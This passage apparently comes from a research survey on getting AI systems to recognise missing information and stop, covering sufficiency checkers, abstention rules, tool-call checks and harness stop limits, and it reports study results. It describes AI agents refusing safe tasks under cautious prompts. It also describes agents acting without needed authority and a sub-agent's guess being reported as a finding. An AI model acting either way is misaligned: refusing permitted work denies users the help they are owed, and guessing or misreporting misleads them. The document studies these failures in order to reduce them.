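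Each unusable payload would need a usable counterpart that differs only in containing the value. Usman included such a control. When support tickets contained the customer's words, all four commercial models filled in every required field correctly in 20 out of 20 cases. *When 200 OK Is Not an Answer* (2026) likewise tested detectors of unusable web responses on 99 unusable and 195 usable examples, so a detector couldn't do well by rejecting everything.

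If all 688 items had twins, finding no false alarms would put the true rate below about 0.4% with 95% confidence. The researchers would know the correct value for each usable payload, so a program could check those answers without a language model as judge.

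## Sufficiency checks and stop rules run by the software

With a status line, the model that writes the answer still decides whether it has enough information. A developer can instead have a separate checker read the evidence first and decide, or use fixed rules in the harness. Either can stop a run regardless of what the answering model would have written, but a checker, like the answering model, can fail to notice that information is missing.

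### Labelling the evidence

*Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) introduced the best-known checker. It defines a context as sufficient for a question if the information in it supports some plausible answer. "Ali lives in Paris" is not sufficient for the question of which country Ali lives in, because there is also a Paris in Texas. Adding that Ali took a train from Paris to Marseille makes it sufficient. The checker doesn't need the correct answer, so it can run on live questions. But it can label a context sufficient even when the text is false, as when a passage gives the wrong date for an event and the question asks for that date.

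Joren and colleagues tested several checkers on 115 pairs of questions and contexts that people had labelled as sufficient or insufficient. Gemini 1.5 Pro, given one worked example, agreed with 93% of the labels. Its precision and recall imply that it caught 49 of the 53 insufficient contexts and wrongly rejected 4 of the 62 sufficient ones. FLAMe, a smaller and cheaper model, caught 43 and also wrongly rejected 4.

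FLAMe could read only short texts, so the researchers split each context into chunks of 1,600 tokens and counted the whole context as sufficient if any one chunk was. This rule fails when the answer needs facts from two different chunks. *SURE-RAG* (2026) argues more generally that sufficiency is a property of the whole set of retrieved passages, not of any one passage.

Joren and colleagues then used Gemini's labels to sort the errors of several 2024 models. Even with sufficient context, the models usually gave more wrong answers than abstentions, so better retrieval alone would not have fixed the problem. With insufficient context, they often answered wrongly instead of abstaining. Supplying documents also made them more likely to answer. Gemini 1.5 Pro abstained on every question without documents but on 18.6% with them.

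However, the models also answered 35% to 62% of questions correctly when the context was insufficient. Sometimes they remembered the missing fact, and sometimes they guessed correctly between two options. A gate that blocked every insufficient context would discard these answers. Joren and colleagues therefore combined the label with the model's confidence in its answer:

predicted risk of a wrong answer = σ(a·s + b·p + k)

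Here s is 1 if the context is sufficient and 0 otherwise, p is the confidence, and σ is the function used in probes. The weights a and b and the constant k are learned from earlier answers. The system abstains if the predicted risk is above a chosen threshold.

Compared with using confidence alone, combining it with a sufficiency label raised by 2–10% the share of given answers that were correct for Gemini, GPT and Gemma models. For Gemma 27B, the gain exceeded 10% on the HotpotQA dataset at the strictest thresholds, but on the MuSiQue dataset, training gave the label no weight.

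The researchers also tried to teach abstention directly by making "I don't know" the answer in a fifth of the training examples. When they used that answer for questions with insufficient context, Mistral 3 7B's abstention rate on MuSiQue fell from 11.8% to 2.2%. The other four fifths of the examples had taught it to answer. A separate checker avoids this side effect because it leaves the answering model unchanged.

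### Harder tests and newer checkers

A checker can do well on an easy test without judging sufficiency. In *Relevance Is Not Sufficient Evidence*, Chen, Hua and Xiao (2026) scored checkers by how often they ranked a sufficient case above a matching insufficient one, counting ties as half. On SQuAD 2.0, a program that only counted how many of the question's words appeared in the passage scored 0.993 when the unanswerable questions were unrelated to the passage, but 0.573, close to chance, when people had written them about that passage.

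Chen and colleagues ran Joren and colleagues' prompt on a current model, GPT-6 Luna, using six sets of matched cases. It scored 0.784 on average. For a checker that answers only yes or no, this score equals

(1 + H − FA)/2

where H is the share of insufficient contexts it catches and FA is the share of sufficient ones it wrongly rejects. GPT-6 Luna's hit rate was therefore about 57 percentage points above its false-alarm rate. On Joren and colleagues' 115 cases, the difference for the much older Gemini 1.5 Pro was 86 points. The newer cases are probably harder, so a checker's accuracy on one test may say little about its accuracy in a particular application.

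Chen and colleagues' own checker, RINSE, adds up three signals: whether the passages cover each part of the question, whether any passage contains a likely answer, and whether a small language model's activations resemble those it produces when the evidence is sufficient. It scored 0.837 and took about 37 milliseconds per question. The researchers then ran it before 12 open models that they had told to reply "unanswerable" when the documents lacked the answer.

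| | Without RINSE | With RINSE |
|---|---|---|
| Answered despite insufficient evidence | 63.6% | 51.1% |
| Answered with sufficient evidence | 86.1% | 78.3% |
| d′ for the whole system | 0.74 | 0.75 |

The gate made the systems more cautious but barely better at choosing when to abstain. These figures are averages, so some of the 12 models may have gained more. The gate also cut the time spent generating answers by 13.3%, a benefit that doesn't depend on choosing better when to abstain.

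A checker may do better if it has to look for specific facts. To say which of two films came out first, for example, a system needs both release dates. Zhang and Sun (2026), in *Knowing When the Evidence Is Enough*, built a system called CERTIFY around such requirements:

1. A language model splits the question into single facts, without seeing any documents.
2. The system searches for each fact separately, and a model judges whether each passage states it.
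3. A further check tests whether the passage is about the right person or thing.
4. Code works out whether the accepted facts are enough to derive the answer. If not, the system abstains and names a missing fact.

Zhang and Sun paired each question with a twin whose evidence was absent from the document collection. CERTIFY answered 8.2% of the twins in one collection and 7.6% in another, but it also answered only 44.3% and 22.8% of the original questions. Some of its abstentions on the originals were reasonable because the search had not found the evidence. CERTIFY also required considerable extra work, averaging 17 to 22 model calls per question.

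Naming the missing fact makes an abstention more useful. In the cases where Zhang and Sun could check this, CERTIFY identified the deleted fact 87.6% of the time, compared with 48.2% for a random choice among the required facts. Selecting passages by requirement also helped the answering model, which was correct 80.0% of the time when given the selected passages and CERTIFY's derivation of the answer, and 56.7% of the time when given everything the search had found.

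Code makes CERTIFY's final decision, but it relies on a language model to match facts with passages. Among the twins that CERTIFY wrongly answered, a second model found a false match in 52% to 77% of cases, depending on the collection. In those cases, the code applied its rule correctly to a fact that the passage didn't state. Detecting missing information therefore depended on the matching model instead of the answering model.

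### A pipeline that can stop

The following pseudocode searches for evidence, checks it, and either answers or stops. It allows two searches.

```
respond(question):
    evidence = []
    query = question
    repeat 2 times:
        result = search(query)
        if result.status is not "ok":
            return STOP("search failed")
        add result.passages to evidence
        check = checker(question, evidence)
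        if check.label is "sufficient":
            return answer(question, evidence)
        query = question + check.missing
    return STOP("evidence not found", check.missing)
```

Suppose an employee asks what notice period the lease on the Leeds office requires. The lease itself is missing from the document collection, so the pipeline runs as follows:

1. The first search finds a letter with the office's rent and the start date of the lease. The checker returns "insufficient" and names the notice period as missing.
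2. The second search adds "notice period" to the query and finds the lease for the Manchester office, which requires six months. The checker again returns "insufficient", because this is a different lease.
3. The loop ends, and the software reports that it could not find the notice period for the Leeds office.

The answering model never runs, so it can't guess six months. But if the checker mistakes the Manchester lease for the Leeds one, the software will pass it to the answering model, and the employee will probably get the wrong notice period.

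A search limit can stop a system from searching without making it abstain. *S2G-RAG* (Li, Zou and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar loop, in which a small trained model judges whether the evidence is sufficient and lists what the next search should look for. Asked where the director of *Home Alone* was born, the system might find that the director was Chris Columbus and then search for his country of birth. After four searches, however, it answers with whatever it has found.

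Some checkers use more than two labels. The prompt in *MARA* (2026) also allows "partially sufficient", for text that is relevant but lacks critical details. In the pseudocode, any label except "sufficient" triggers another search, so text with a partial or garbled label can't reach the answering model.

### What the checker's mistakes cost

Suppose a checker catches 90% of insufficient contexts and wrongly rejects 10% of sufficient ones. For simplicity, also suppose the answering model is always right with sufficient context and always wrong without it. The results for 1,000 questions depend heavily on how often the context is insufficient.

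| | 5% insufficient | 40% insufficient |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers without the checker | 50 | 400 |
| Wrong answers with the checker | 5 | 40 |
| Needless stops | 95 | 60 |
| Correct answers | 855 | 540 |
| Share of given answers that are wrong | 0.6% | 6.9% |
| Share of stops that are needless | 68% | 14% |

In both cases the checker removes nine tenths of the wrong answers, and the system fails on 10% of questions, counting needless stops as failures. Failures fall from 400 to 100 at the higher rate of insufficiency but rise from 50 to 100 at the lower rate, where about two thirds of the warnings are false.

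Whether this is worthwhile depends on the harm each mistake does. If q is the share of questions with insufficient evidence, the checker reduces total harm when one wrong answer does more harm than

(1 − q) × FA ÷ (q × H)

needless stops. For this checker, that figure is about 2.1 at the lower rate and 0.17 at the higher one. A hospital might readily accept the first trade, while a general search assistant might not.

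Real checkers can be much worse than this invented one. Li and colleagues' checker called 6.4% of insufficient contexts sufficient, but it also called 31.6% of sufficient contexts insufficient. If 50 of 1,000 questions lacked sufficient evidence, it would wrongly reject about 300 of the other 950. In their system, a false alarm usually leads only to another search, but the checker would be far more disruptive if each alarm ended the run.

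The answering model may catch some of the checker's misses, since it can also abstain. If it abstained on 60% of insufficient contexts and its mistakes were unrelated to the checker's, 4% of those contexts would lead to a wrong answer. But the mistakes are probably related, because a passage about the wrong lease can mislead both models.

### Checks around an agent's actions

An agent needs other checks because it can cause harm without giving a wrong answer. Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian call the incentive to proceed without the necessary information or authority "compliance bias". They point to the tests already mentioned that reward carrying on, and to web-agent graders that give a score of zero both to an agent that abstains and to one that leaks a user's credit card details.

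Their alternative is a wrapper around each tool, which looks for three kinds of gap.

| Gap | Example | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | The user wants to give Sarah a $500 bonus, but the firm employs two Sarahs | Code blocks the call until every required field has a value |
| Authority | The agent is about to pay a $5,000 bonus without explicit approval | A separate model, GPT-4o, looks for approval in the conversation |
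| Verification | The agent has asked a server to restart but doesn't know whether it did | Code checks the server's state up to five times |

A blocked call returns an error that names the problem, such as a missing employee number. The agent can then ask for that detail instead of giving a general refusal.

Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian tested seven models on 144 scenarios about staff records and server administration. The agent should have stopped or raised a warning in 120 of them, and the other 24 were the safe tasks described earlier. The table shows how four of the models did with no policy, with a cautious instruction, and with the software checks.

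| Model | Hazardous scenarios stopped or flagged: none / instruction / checks | Safe scenarios completed: none / instruction / checks |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 53% / 83% / 90% | 79% / 4% / 92% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 51% / 63% / 88% | 92% / 83% / 75% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 62% / 76% / 90% | 29% / 8% / 79% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 80% / 82% / 91% | 46% / 63% / 92% |

Across all seven models, the checks stopped or flagged 87.5% to 91% of the hazardous scenarios, and the agents completed 75% to 92% of the safe ones. Only Llama completed fewer safe scenarios with the checks than with no policy.

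The results are promising, but the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the software. In the runs with checks, the prompt also included a sentence telling the agent to go ahead if the user had already confirmed the action. The instruction-only prompt lacked that sentence, which may explain much of GPT-4o's rise from 1 completed safe task to 22.

The blocking figure should also be read with caution, because the researchers counted warnings from the verification check as blocks even though that check runs after the action. A warning that nobody can confirm a restart is useful, but it doesn't prevent the restart.

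A rule that every field must have a value will accept an invented reason for a bonus unless the software can compare that reason with a record. The authority check relies on GPT-4o's reading of the conversation, so it too can miss a gap or report one that doesn't exist.

### Stopping during reasoning

Software can also stop a model partway through its reasoning. Davidov, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When to Quit*, derived a rule for this from two quantities. One is V, the probability that the final answer will be correct given the question and the text so far. The other is r, the value of stopping when a correct answer is worth 1 and a wrong answer 0. The software stops the model as soon as

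V < r

For example, if passing a problem to a person is worth 0.3 and V falls from 0.6 to 0.45 and then to 0.2, the software stops at the third estimate because continuing would be worth only 0.2 on average. Davidov and colleagues prove that, if V is exact, this rule scores at least as well on average as letting the model finish every time.

They estimated V at each token with a probe trained on completed reasoning traces. They labelled every position in a trace by whether the trace's final answer was correct. Kamiński and colleagues instead used a probe to detect missing information and trigger a question to the user.

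The rule worked well on difficult maths. Phi-3-mini, a small model, solved 16% of a set of olympiad problems. When the software stopped it on 90% of them, 64% of its remaining answers were correct, compared with 34% under the best alternative applied before the reasoning began or at a fixed point. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the rule raised accuracy on the answered problems from 43% to 91%, compared with 75% under the best alternative.

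These gains came from answering very few problems. Out of 1,000 olympiad problems, Phi-3-mini would normally get 160 right and 840 wrong. With the strict threshold, it would answer 100 and get 64 right. The rule would prevent 804 wrong answers and lose 96 correct ones. That could be worthwhile if a stronger model or a person handled the other 900.

All these maths problems had answers, so a low V meant the model would probably fail, whatever the reason. The experiment doesn't show that V would also fall when a problem lacked a necessary fact. Wagner's results suggest it might not, since confidence in an answer was a poor guide to whether the question could be answered. The method also won't work with most commercial models, because it needs access to their activations.

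### Sub-agents that explain why they stopped

Large systems often have a coordinator, a model that passes each request to a smaller, specialised model called a sub-agent. If the sub-agent guesses, the coordinator may present that guess as a finding. *EARS* (Xie, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes an example from a commercial shopping platform. A merchant asked for male customers aged 30 to 50, but the sub-agent had no access to gender or age. Instead, it searched for customer tags containing "male" and "30-50 years old", and the coordinator reported that there were no such customers.

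Xie and colleagues trained the sub-agents to return a fixed category and a reason in these cases:

- Ambiguous query: the request could mean several different things.
- Insufficient input: the request is clear, but a necessary detail is missing.
- Missing capability: the sub-agent can't do what the user wants.
- Misrouting: another sub-agent should handle the request.

For the request about male customers, the trained sub-agent returned "Missing Capability" with an explanation that the gender and age filters were unavailable. The coordinator could then tell the merchant this and suggest available filters. If a request had been misrouted, the coordinator could call the right sub-agent without involving the user.

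The training data came from about 13,800 real requests. Several large models labelled them, and the researchers kept an abstention label only when all the models agreed on the category. The next table compares the trained sub-agents with the originals, which were tested with and without a prompt describing the four categories.

| Share of correct responses | Original | Prompt only | Trained |
|---|---|---|---|
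| All requests | 68.5% | 70.5% | 78.9% |
| Customer groups: meaning of the output | 61.9% | 65.8% | 82.7% |
| Sales analysis: meaning of the output | 75.1% | 75.1% | 75.0% |

Almost all the improvement came from the sub-agent that selects groups of customers. Abstaining was the right response to about 24% of its requests, compared with fewer than 2% of requests for sales analysis. This suggests that the gain came from abstention rather than from a general improvement in the models.

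Experts also reviewed 2,000 requests from the live service and agreed with 93% of the trained sub-agents' abstentions. But the sub-agents abstained on only 70% of the requests where they should have. They made the right choice about whether to abstain on 93% of the reviewed requests. These figures imply that they needlessly abstained on between 1% and 2% of the requests they could have handled.

Xie and colleagues put the one-time cost of training at $3,293, compared with about $90,000 a month to run Gemini 2.5 Flash as a separate checker on 10 million requests. Training saves money by giving the detection task back to the sub-agent, so nothing outside the sub-agent looks for the 30% of cases it misses.

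### Plain rules in the harness

Some stop rules need no judgement about the evidence. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (Joshi, 2026) lists 30 decisions that the software around a model has to make, drawn mainly from Joshi's own harness. Joshi argues that code should enforce important behaviour, because an instruction in the prompt "changes how likely a habit is, not whether it happens". Joshi marks this as a belief, not a tested result, though it fits the wide variation between prompts in other studies.

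A step limit is the simplest such rule. Joshi's harness allows about 100 steps in a run. The harness should also record exactly one reason why each run ended, such as "finished", "step limit" or "provider failed". Otherwise, a run that stopped halfway may look complete to the user or the next program.

Retries also need a single overall limit. In Joshi's harness, one part of the software tried a failing request three times and another repeated that up to six times, allowing 18 attempts in total. A developer who looked at only one part would expect three or six. The harness also displayed a ten-minute deadline, but a different limit ended the run after about 260 seconds.

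Joshi recommends replacing a blank tool result with a sentence such as "(completed with no output)", which works for a command that normally prints nothing. For a customer search, that sentence would be as ambiguous as an empty list, so the software should also report, where possible, whether the search terms were valid.

Output forms should let the model leave a field null and give a reason. In Usman's experiment, GPT-5.5 invented a value every time the form required one and never when it could abstain. The harness must also accept null as a valid result, because re-prompting the model until every field has a value restores the pressure to guess.

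The harness can also detect some silent failures and report them as errors. Before the model sees an account balance, code can check that the value is a number, belongs to the right account and has a recent date. The string #Zx!! would fail the first check, so the harness would replace the status "ok" with an error stating that the value is not a number. These checks run before the model can use a bad value, whereas Kaynar and colleagues' monitor checked the final answer.

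Each test catches only the fault it was written to find. A test that checks for a number would accept an old balance, and a test that checks the date would accept a sales table with half its data missing. The developer has to know which facts a sound result should contain, and the tool has to return them.

A reported failure can also be false. Joshi checked the harness against the paper's own list of 30 items and found that 11 held, 14 did not and 5 were not tested. In one test, the harness reported that a command had exceeded its three-second limit, but the command kept running and finished its work. If that command had made a payment, an agent that trusted the error and tried again could have paid twice.
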